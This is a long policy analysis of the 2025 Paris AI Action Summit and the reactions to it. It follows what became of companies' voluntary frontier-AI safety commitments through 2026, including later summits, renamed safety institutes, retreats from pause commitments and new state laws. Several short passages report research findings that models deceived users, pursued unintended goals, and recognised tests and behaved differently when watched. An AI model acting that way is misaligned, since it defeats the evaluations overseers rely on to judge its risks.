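Signing would have been a much larger concession for the United States if the earlier promise of "clear monitoring" had survived. Other countries could have read American companies' published frameworks without permission, but to check whether a company followed its framework, they would have needed the cooperation of the company or its government. The Seoul text gives home governments an advantage here because companies are to share with them details too sensitive to publish. For eleven of the companies, the home government was the United States,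 whose vice president had just told the summit that he was not there to talk about safety.

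## How critics and defenders judged the summit

The American and British refusals to sign the Paris statement dominated the headlines, but most people who judged the summit in February 2025 argued about its agenda. Critics of the statement disagreed about whether refusing to sign it was a mistake. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that he was glad the two governments had refused. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the UK was risking its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI.

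### The case that Paris broke a working process

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement. He expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, and thought governments were moving too slowly to be ready. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks and on the disruption of work.

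Amodei was happier about the company commitments. He welcomed promises from "over 16" companies to follow safety plans, and asked governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and help outside evaluators measure the risks. That was the number of companies that had made the promise, not the number that had published a framework. He had a commercial interest in the proposal, since Anthropic's framework got the best grade from both Midas and SaferAI, and compulsory transparency would probably have been less of a burden for his company than for its rivals.

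The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had complained that the leaked draft contained nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, CSIS reported. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) quotes a statement in which Tegmark blamed the refusals to sign on the weakness of the text. That fits the British explanation, but the reported American objections were to things the text did contain.

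Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet warned in their commentary for RUSI of an "AI safety winter", a reference to the "AI winters" in which funding for AI research dried up. They thought the timing made the neglect of safety worse. OpenAI had just announced its $500 billion Stargate project, the Bank of China had proposed $137 billion for AI infrastructure, and France and the EU were adding their own programmes. Governments were cooperating less on safety, and Campos and Touzet thought they needed to cooperate more because developers in such a race have more reason to cut corners.

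Most of these complaints are about the summit's silence on severe risks. Wildeford argued more specifically that voluntary commitments work only if people care enough to shame companies into keeping them. His example was Mistral, which, as far as he could tell, faced no criticism for lacking a framework.

Keeping a safety promise takes money and time, because a company has to run tests and may have to delay a profitable model. In return, it gets a better reputation and some assurance that its competitors are doing the same. Both benefits depend on someone checking whether companies keep their promises. If nobody compares their safety frameworks in public, a company gets little credit for being careful and loses nothing by being careless, so it has less reason to keep its promise.

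The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, set out four conditions for relying on voluntary commitments:

- There are only a few relevant companies, and others can hold them responsible.
- The companies are willing to cooperate.
- Outsiders can see what the companies are actually doing.
- Someone can and would step in if a company went dangerously back on its word.

He thought only the first condition roughly held. Meta's framework convinced him that the company did not intend to cooperate, and he had no faith that the Trump administration would intervene. A stocktake in Paris would have helped with the third condition and put some pressure on companies over the second, but it would have done nothing about the fourth.

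Mowshowitz and Wildeford also disagreed about the companies' incentives, which affect how much a stocktake could have achieved. Wildeford compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the others do. Mowshowitz insisted that it was a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to keep the agreement as long as the others do. A public review can help in a stag hunt even without penalties, because it reassures each company about its rivals, but a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties for breaking the promise. Google DeepMind had written that its own protocols might depend on others adopting similar ones, which fits the stag hunt, though a company would be likely to say this in either case.

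The critics' argument is weakest where it assumes that the process had been working. Nobody had reviewed the companies' promises before Paris, and no text from Seoul had required a review. Wildeford himself applauded the new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and credited the summit with a strong role in producing them. He also expected the consensus on AI to have changed again by 2026, as it had every year since 2022. On his account, companies published their frameworks because of the summit's date, but the organisers then did nothing with them.

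### The case that the change was right

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the result. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025), he traced the safety agenda to two appeals from 2023, an open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments and a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He thought policymakers were embarrassed to endorse these fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they settled on "AI safety", a phrase vague enough to cover both the fears and more ordinary problems. In his view, Paris gave governments a chance to drop the speculative part for good, and the United States and the UK should have signed the summit statement to make sure that happened.

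MacCarthy wanted governments to keep checking models. His list of real risks includes disinformation, powerful cyberattacks, and non-experts developing biological or chemical weapons, and he thought developers had to manage these in the model itself. He praised the British and American institutes for jointly testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 under voluntary arrangements with the companies. He wanted such institutes to keep companies working on these risks.

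But weapons and cyberattacks are also the main subjects of the companies' safety frameworks, so his argument supports a stocktake at least as well as it supports the summit. The Paris statement also didn't concentrate on the risks he called real. It mentions only one of them, the threat to information integrity. His best evidence of a change of focus is the new name of the UK's institute, but the UK government, which renamed it, had refused to sign the statement.

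MacCarthy and the critics disagreed about loss of control, which he considered far-fetched. Amodei cited Anthropic research in which models deceived users and pursued unintended goals, even after training that seemed harmless. In February 2025, this was evidence of a possible mechanism, though not of a disaster under way. It was enough to show that Bouverot went too far in claiming there was no evidence, and to justify asking companies whether their frameworks covered the problem.

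Diplo, in its commentary on eTrade for all, defended the summit more broadly and called its turn to present concerns "a leap forward". It praised the attention to market concentration, the support for the United Nations and the firm wording that countries "must" have ownership of their own transition strategies. It also expected lasting consequences for people who work on AI safety, comparing their situation to that of fact-checkers after Meta dropped its fact-checking programme.

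Mike Bracken, a founding partner at the consultancy Public Digital, defended the summit by its results. He told Computer Weekly that the government events that matter lead to "institutions, money, change and delivery". By that standard, he thought Current AI and the sustainability coalition mattered far more than the statement or the missing signatures. The test is sensible, but the company commitments also do badly on it. Although some companies had delivered their frameworks, the summit provided no institution or money to act on them.

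Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and work. They were still disappointed, because they thought the leading democracies had failed to agree on a shared approach to regulation. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, called the summit energising in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) and asked for guardrails based on "science, not science fiction".

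Her colleague Rob Reich argued in the same article that DeepSeek's success had disproved the idea that talk of safety merely protects established companies, since a newcomer had reached the frontier cheaply despite such talk. His argument is only partly convincing, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company with few Western obligations, is a poor test of whether Western safety rules would hold back a European start-up.

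### Whether a wider summit had to drop the follow-up

The defenders' most appealing argument is that the Paris summit was more representative than its predecessors. CSIS pointed out that far more governments signed the Paris statement than the Bletchley or Seoul declarations. Severe risks, jobs, data and dependence on foreign suppliers all cross borders, so a government with no frontier developer of its own has good reason to want a say in them.

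None of this required the organisers to drop a review of the frameworks. Around 100 side events accompanied the official programme over about ten days, and preparations already ran in five parallel tracks. A two-hour session with the signatory companies would not have crowded out work on jobs or public-interest AI. Many of the newcomers might have found it useful, since they had no AI safety institute to read the frameworks for them.

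The summit's size made it harder to agree on a text. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, the result is often "platitudes". But smaller groups signed separate texts in Paris, such as the charter for Current AI, and the governments most interested in the company commitments could have done the same. The summit's size is therefore a fair excuse for the clause in the main statement, but not for the lack of a session or a separate document on the commitments.

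### What civil society groups objected to

Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and contained "no tools" to hold technology companies accountable for harm. She also wanted governments to invest in alternatives to a few large companies, so that the public would not spend a generation paying them "extortionate rent". She gave the hosts some credit for the new foundation, which she thought might provide such alternatives if it received enough support and stayed independent.

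Digital rights groups were harsher. Claire Fernandez, executive director of the European network EDRi, told Hersey that Macron had put on "a Trumpian show of force" for investment and deregulation while the summit ignored the harm AI does to people and the environment. In a post from Paris, EDRi objected that the summit had put business needs above the public interest and that enforcement of the EU's AI Act was still weak. In *AI Summit*, ARTICLE 19 accused participants of paying lip service to human rights. The French group La Quadrature du Net, in *AI Action Summit*, feared that Europe's rush to deploy AI could lead to "a kind of techno-fascism".

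These reactions complicate the defence that the summit turned from speculative dangers to present ones. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who studies the ethics of AI, told Davies that the statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". He also thought the summit should have said more about two of the hosts' own themes, unequal access to computing power and fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, especially in the Global South. Galissaire complained that the signatories had committed only to more talking about fundamental rights.

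The groups judged the summit more favorably on the environment, though not unanimously. Galissaire looked forward to the results of the planned observatory on AI's energy use. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch wrote that the debate about making AI itself sustainable had become a lasting part of international politics. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* criticized speakers for too often presenting AI as a tool for sustainability when its infrastructure was already straining the climate. Kak and Myers West also objected to the prominence of military AI at the summit, which they saw as another product of the race between countries.

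On the day the summit opened, Amnesty International's *GLOBAL/FRANCE* (2025) called for binding and enforceable regulation and warned governments not to let corporate interests sway them. The hosts could fairly answer that a two-day summit cannot pass laws, and that money for public-interest AI does address corporate power. For groups that wanted binding rules, though, a review of voluntary promises would have been a small gain at best, which probably explains why so few of them mentioned the safety frameworks.

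They still had more in common with the safety specialists than MacCarthy or Diplo implied. Both groups wanted outsiders to be able to check what companies do. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that safety researchers at the side events were engaging seriously with present-day harms. An official session on the frameworks could have discussed harms such as discrimination and child sexual exploitation, which Cohere's framework already covered.

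### Proposals for a different forum

Some critics concluded that a large public summit was the wrong place to work on frontier safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, advised against trying to steer the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals. He thought that discussing extreme risks alongside economic growth, diversity and social harms would confuse issues that governments understand better separately, and would satisfy nobody.

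He proposed a dedicated channel for safety and security that closely involved technical and security experts. It would begin with Britain and the United States, whose institutes had the most relevant expertise, and expand to allied countries with advanced AI, perhaps through the network of safety institutes. Countries on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides reach a common understanding. He suggested starting with threats no major power wants, such as criminals or other non-state groups using AI to disrupt critical infrastructure.

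Ó hÉigeartaigh expected this to suit Washington better than a broad agenda because it would require fewer rules across society. One difficulty is that the Trump administration had reportedly just left its own institute's staff out of the Paris delegation. Such a channel might also improve the companies' frameworks without the public learning which companies had broken their promises. Connor Axiotes, whom Mowshowitz quoted, proposed a simpler version in which the safety institutes would hold their own conferences, so that nobody would have to persuade each new host to put safety on the agenda.

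The most detailed plan came out on 3 February, a week before the leaders met in Paris. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), proposed dividing the summits into two tracks. A core group of governments with significant AI capabilities would work on governing the most advanced systems, with the leading companies taking part, possibly as observers. A much larger group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest.

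The core group in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* could have had fifteen countries and the EU as members. It included all six home countries of the companies that had made the Seoul commitments, so every government with direct authority over one of those companies would have taken part. The memo also envisaged meetings of ministers and technical experts between summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments, and suggested that a small secretariat could track it too. This is the closest any of the proposals came to a regular review of progress.

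The memo's proposal has two weaknesses. The wider group might resent being left to discuss the benefits while richer countries dealt with the dangers, and may not be satisfied by the memo's defence that poorer countries already have a voice in other institutions. The memo also left each host with final authority over what its summit delivered, so a host with France's priorities could still have ignored a progress report on the frameworks.

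In their RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet supported the two tracks but suggested a new forum if those failed, modelled on the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Government scientists shared knowledge about civilian technology there, and Campos and Touzet credit such meetings with helping to create a lasting forum on nuclear governance during the Cold War. The comparison gives some hope that rivals can talk to each other, but governments controlled nuclear technology in 1955, whereas private companies develop frontier AI.

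Velasco, Schuler and colleagues argued for separate tracks again in a July 2026 update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, because the series still relied on host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI announced that it would track summit commitments itself. By contrast, some European officials told CSIS in February 2025 that they were considering asking for no more summits, so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies such as the UN scientific panel.

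Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, argued that the summit should have turned voluntary commitments into requirements for companies to run safety tests before releasing new systems and to share the results. She also wanted clearer thresholds that would trigger further audits, and a deadline for creating binding international law. She drew a comparison with seatbelts, which became compulsory only after thousands of deaths.

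No summit could have imposed such requirements, because legislatures would have had to pass them. Leaders could have set a date for negotiations, but they had just struggled to agree on a text with no obligations. Amodei's more modest request was that governments enforce only the transparency of safety plans. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, but they would have to disclose them and say whether they were following them.

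### Where they disagree about the facts

Much of this argument depends on whether attention from a summit changes what companies do. Velasco and colleagues were confident that it does, writing that the early summits had given safety teams inside AI companies more influence and encouraged companies to work together. They had consulted organisers of the earlier summits, who were well placed to know but also had reason to think their work had mattered. Their memo's executive summary and introduction give no examples from inside a company.

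The publication dates are better evidence. Several companies released frameworks in the last days before Paris, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Nobody had announced a formal review, which suggests that a date and some publicity were enough to get the frameworks published. Whether companies would also follow them without a review could become clear only later, when a framework stood in the way of a release or a competitor relaxed its own.

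The critics also assumed, mostly without arguing for it, that a stocktake was possible with the Trump administration in office. Ó hÉigeartaigh addressed this problem most explicitly, writing that any international cooperation realistically needs American support. Given Vance's warnings in Paris, the administration would probably not have supported a finding by governments that named American companies as having broken their promises, and the companies might have stayed away.

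The hosts could still have invited the companies to explain their frameworks in a public session without asking Washington to endorse anything. American politics could have prevented a strong collective verdict in February, but it does not explain the lack of preparation in 2024, before Trump took office.

The critics also disagree about whether voluntary promises delay law or prepare the way for it. Transformer called for an end to "non-binding commitments", which it considered a pretence of progress. Mowshowitz concluded that supporters of regulation should have secured it while it was still politically possible. If they are right, the months spent on the Seoul commitments set back regulation, because governments could cite the companies' promises as a reason to wait.

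Velasco and colleagues saw the commitments as groundwork and noted that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had built on them. Campos and Touzet found promising material on risk management in the early drafts of that code. Mowshowitz relayed a report that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, intended to make companies hand over models for testing, which would have turned a voluntary promise from Bletchley into a legal duty.

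The British example was only a stated intention. The European one is firmer, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the memo's. The EU had already passed the AI Act, and the code spelled out duties that the law imposed on developers. Voluntary frameworks gave the drafters practices to copy after legislators had decided to regulate, which does not show that voluntary promises make legislators more willing to regulate.

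## Whether voluntary safety commitments lost political momentum after Paris

Campos and Touzet's warning of an "AI safety winter" in February 2025 contained several predictions. Summits might stop discussing the companies' commitments, governments might wind down the bodies that could examine them, and companies might stop keeping them. Even if all three happened, that would not prove the commitments had lost political momentum if legislators had meanwhile turned them into law. The evidence up to early December 2026 differs in each case, as does the part Paris played. Donald Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit and developers were already racing each other, so some of what followed would probably have happened whatever agenda the French had set.

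### Summits after Paris

India, France's co-chair in Paris, hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Perrigo (2026), in TIME, called it the largest AI summit ever and wrote that hundreds of thousands of people came over six days. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration. The Paris statement had about 60 signatories. The New Delhi declaration contains voluntary principles under seven headings, which the hosts called "Chakras".

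There is no sign that the organisers took stock of the Seoul commitments. They instead announced new ones, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune (2026) described as voluntary agreements joined by both global frontier developers and Indian companies. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reported that one commits companies to producing evidence about how people use AI, to help governments make policy. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) mentioned jobs as one of the policy issues, and reported that companies would also evaluate models in more languages and local contexts.

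Fortune listed the New Delhi commitments on usage data and multilingual testing under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", which overstates their connection to safety. Testing in more languages can improve safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi. But neither commitment has much to do with risk thresholds, or with what a company does when a model becomes too dangerous to release. Companies had by then made promises at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, and no summit had formally reported on whether they had kept the earlier ones.

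The Indian hosts knew the subject. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who announced the commitments, had written a foreword to the second International AI Safety Report, published the same month by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). He highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises particular safeguards if a model gains a certain ability. He called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature". He also tied safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and fair access to data and computing power, much as Bouverot had done before Paris. The summit's results followed those priorities more closely than they followed the thresholds and if-then commitments.

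By contrast, Bengio and his colleagues narrowed their second report to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first report had covered. The second report also had a better place on the summit schedule than the first had in Paris, since Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, expected the Indian summit to showcase it. Governments therefore still had an up-to-date account of frontier risks to work from. But the 29 countries listed as having nominated experts to advise on it include China and not the United States.

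Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, sets out two priorities: using AI as a driver of prosperity for all and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the CERN laboratory, as its delegate for the summit. An earlier announcement, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), named human and fundamental rights as one focus and said the country wanted to present itself as a hub for research and innovation.

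Safe use is a more prominent aim than anything comparable in the Paris statement, but the Seoul commitments mainly cover what companies do before anyone uses a model, and neither announcement mentions those commitments. The gap between summits has also grown each time, from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. The Seoul commitments will be three years old when the Geneva summit opens.

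Paris probably had its greatest influence on the Indian summit. India had helped prepare the Paris summit, where France had shown that a host could leave the commitments off the programme without any government formally objecting. Even a modest session on the commitments in Paris would have given India a format to repeat or a reason to explain why it was dropping the session. Still, India had its own reasons to put access first, and hosts in this series have always chosen their own agendas. Paris made the omission easier, but India probably would not have built its summit around frontier safety anyway.

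### What became of the safety institutes

Within four months of the Paris summit, Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Britain did so first, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that its institute would become the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and to set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The institute would not work on freedom of speech.

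This was a smaller change than the new name suggests, because weapons and cyberattacks were already central to the institute's work. They are also the risks that companies' safety frameworks most often cover. The institute's staff kept working on the wider subject too, and nine of them served in the fourteen-person secretariat of the second International AI Safety Report, which has a section on loss of control. Narayan named the institute in his foreword as part of Britain's effort to strengthen international partnerships.

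The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers and asked it to evaluate models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard American companies against what he considered burdensome foreign regulation, which JD Vance had complained about in Paris four months earlier.

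A body with these tasks can still find out what a model can do. But it is poorly suited to an international review of company promises, because its remit includes resisting foreign pressure on the same companies. Most of the twenty signatories are American, so the new remit affected the government best placed to ask them for evidence.

The international network of institutes survived, but its members also changed its name in December 2025, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name describes a technical group that works on how to test models. This work is useful because nobody can enforce a threshold without a reliable test, but it moves the network further from monitoring commitments, which an early draft of the Paris statement had promised.

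Little of this depended on what happened at the summit. Kyle made his announcement so soon afterwards that officials had almost certainly prepared it beforehand. Lutnick's decision followed from the change of administration, which had reportedly kept the institute's staff out of the Paris delegation before anyone had signed or refused to sign the summit declaration. The new American government contributed to the weakness of both the summit and the institute.

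Elsewhere, governments continued to build institutions for managing frontier AI risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were for these risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026 and 22 indicators across six areas. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical evaluation, on verification and compliance, and on accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

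The World Internet Conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and the researchers warn against reading their sample as a ranking. Their conclusion is still close to what critics said about Paris. They ask governments to coordinate verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments, compare them and follow them over time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the programme's two leaders, had described the hotel presentations in Paris, so the two arguments come partly from the same person. SaferAI also contributed, as did MiniMax, a signatory company without a safety framework.

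China's own policy focused more on severe AI risks after the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces the change through official documents. In the month of the Paris summit, the authorities listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in the national emergency plan. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping asked for AI early warning and emergency response systems. That September, the national cybersecurity standards committee added preventing loss of control to its governance principles.

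Most of these documents do not bind companies, and China's binding rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security. But Bouverot had dismissed loss of control for lack of evidence, and within eight months a Chinese standards body was treating it as something to plan for. Evidence from Washington and London alone is therefore not enough to show that momentum declined overall.

### What companies did with their frameworks

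After Paris, companies revised their safety frameworks, but few new ones appeared. METR counted twelve companies with a framework in March 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* gives the same number for December 2025. The Chinese signatories had still not published any frameworks by then.

Bengio and colleagues write that industry commitments "have expanded" and that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. That figure combines first versions with revisions and includes the weeks before the Paris summit. It is evidence that companies kept working on their frameworks, but not that more companies adopted them after the summit.

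Deadlines explain this pattern well. The Seoul summit set one, and companies rushed to meet it. No one in Paris set another, so companies that had missed the first faced no new date when their absence would be noticed. The next two hosts could easily have set one. The omission in Paris probably did matter here, though companies that ignored the first deadline might have ignored a second.

#### Frameworks in use

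Some companies also acted on their written commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls ASL-3 protections, which are tighter security for the model's weights and stronger defences against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Anthropic had not proved that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but applied the protections because it could not clearly rule this out.

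Other developers made similar decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. No summit or regulator had checked the companies' frameworks by then, so this counts against the view that companies would ignore promises nobody reviewed. But a promise to add safeguards is easier to keep than a promise to withhold a model, because safeguards cost money and inconvenience some users but still let the company sell the model.

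Companies retreated from commitments to pause development, which demand more of them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, in which a company that pauses alone falls behind rivals that carry on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By July, according to the Axios report on safety pledges, four leading developers had weakened or dropped commitments of this kind.

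METR's policy director saw the change at Anthropic as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually because no fixed line forces anyone to stop. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one careful company may only give the lead to a careless one. But every signatory company had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and the commitment makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind.

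It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. Companies may change their approach if they publish the change and the reasons, and Anthropic published both. But this permission covers how a company carries out the commitments, and it would make little sense if it let a company remove the strongest of them. There was no official reviewer to ask Anthropic which reading it relied on.

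#### Revisions that outsiders cannot follow

Stelling and colleagues found a less visible version of the same problem, in which some companies made commitments less specific or less firm from one version of a framework to the next without clearly justifying the change. Many revisions are reasonable in a young field, where companies learn that a test does not work or that a threshold was badly chosen. But without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is an improvement or a retreat from the original commitment.

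They also noticed that several companies measure a new model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one developer releases a model that gives some help with a cyberattack, a second can argue that its own model adds little risk because that help is already available, and a third can say the same about a slightly more capable model. Each decision may look reasonable while the whole industry's standard falls. Regularly comparing the companies' frameworks would at least make this decline easy to see.

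The researchers concluded that current frameworks are more useful to companies for developing their risk management than to outsiders for holding those companies to account. This partly explains how the same documents could produce real safeguards in 2025 while their commitments to pause did not hold in 2026. Staff can use a vague framework well because they know what it is supposed to mean, but outsiders can find little in it to object to.

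Testing also became less reliable over the same period, for reasons unrelated to politics. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Safety frameworks depend on these tests to establish whether a model has reached a threshold, so they now provide less protection even when companies follow them faithfully. They also write that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

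#### The causes of the retreat

Anthropic itself cited competition as the cause, and Google DeepMind's framework had allowed for it before Paris. If Mowshowitz was right that the companies were in a stag hunt, a stocktake might have delayed the retreat. It is less likely to have prevented it, because by 2026 a company stood to lose much more by pausing, and some relevant competitors had not made the commitments.

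Chinese developers expanded their voluntary commitments after the summit. Seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, had signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess each model's safety before release and to test it throughout its life. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, one of the events where the Paris signatories had planned to follow up on their commitments. Under the new version, companies should assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

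Chinese developers have also published little evidence that they are keeping their safety commitments. The consultancy Concordia AI surveyed thirteen of them and found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without disclosing the results. In July 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework that other companies can adopt or use as an example for their own, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

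### Safety frameworks become law

Legislators took up the frameworks while the summits neglected them. In July 2025 the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes duties on developers whose models pose systemic risks, and they must show that they comply, either through the code or by other means. California and New York then passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

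| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published July 2025 | Signed September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Developer gives it to the EU's AI Office | Developer publishes and follows it | Developer publishes and implements it |
| Reporting deadline for serious incidents | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, longer for other harms | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours for safety incidents |
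| Consequence | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The code is the most detailed of these, and it is more precise than anything the companies promised in Seoul. Developers have to cover four kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that current models have not reached. They also estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest tier, so that the authorities have time to prepare.

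California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published safety framework, and the company can be fined if it doesn't. Ignoring a framework published under the Seoul commitments would bring only bad publicity. The California law is close to what Dario Amodei had asked governments for after Paris.

That design gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises so loosely that nobody can prove a violation, because the state can punish them for breaking their own promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that the legal definition of a violation is unclear. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the second month after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as its reason, and there is no evidence that the law played any part. Still, a legislature that wants firm thresholds will probably have to write some requirements for them itself.

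Illinois's 2026 legislation added annual audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit checks whether a company follows its published framework, which the framework alone cannot show.

These laws also bind large developers that never made a voluntary commitment, so they cover more than the companies listed in Seoul. The state laws look fairly secure. The president issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but he generally cannot override them without an act of Congress. Congress could still pass one.

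Britain, which had recruited the companies, has not done the same. Its government came to power in 2024 promising to regulate the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that it had not yet done so. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy still listed no bill on frontier AI.

The Paris summit was not responsible for this shift. The EU had passed its AI Act before the summit, and the drafters of the code were already working from the Seoul commitments. California's legislature had approved an earlier bill on frontier models in 2024, which the governor vetoed. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators a tested format that they could require, and that format would have been available without the summit. Mowshowitz had feared that voluntary promises would become an excuse to postpone regulation, but they did not postpone it for long in the EU, California or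 New York.

The retreat of 2026 gave supporters of binding rules a new argument. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory, and cites Anthropic's revision as a reason. If competition pushes even a willing company to drop a promise, a rule that also binds its rivals reduces that pressure.

### The White House accord of September 2026

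On 29 September 2026, the US government returned to voluntary commitments. Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. According to the Associated Press, Trump said the companies had agreed to "self-police" AI development. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vance had also argued against regulation at the Paris summit, but had not proposed an alternative there.

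Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

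The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on oversight. Under the Seoul commitments, a company only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", and SaferAI had found such arrangements largely missing from the companies' frameworks. The accord is less demanding on severe risks. Its four layers are meant to establish whether a company's controls work, but none sets a level of risk at which the company has to stop.

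There is also no common auditor or agreed testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Each could therefore hire a different auditor to apply a different test, and the results would be as hard to compare as the safety frameworks were in 2025. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the text allows for the possibility that governments will later make these measures law.

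All six companies had made the Seoul commitments, but they were only six of the original twenty signatories. The American Seoul signatories Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection and Magic did not sign the accord at its launch. No foreign company signed it, and no other government took part.

#### Follow-up by the task force

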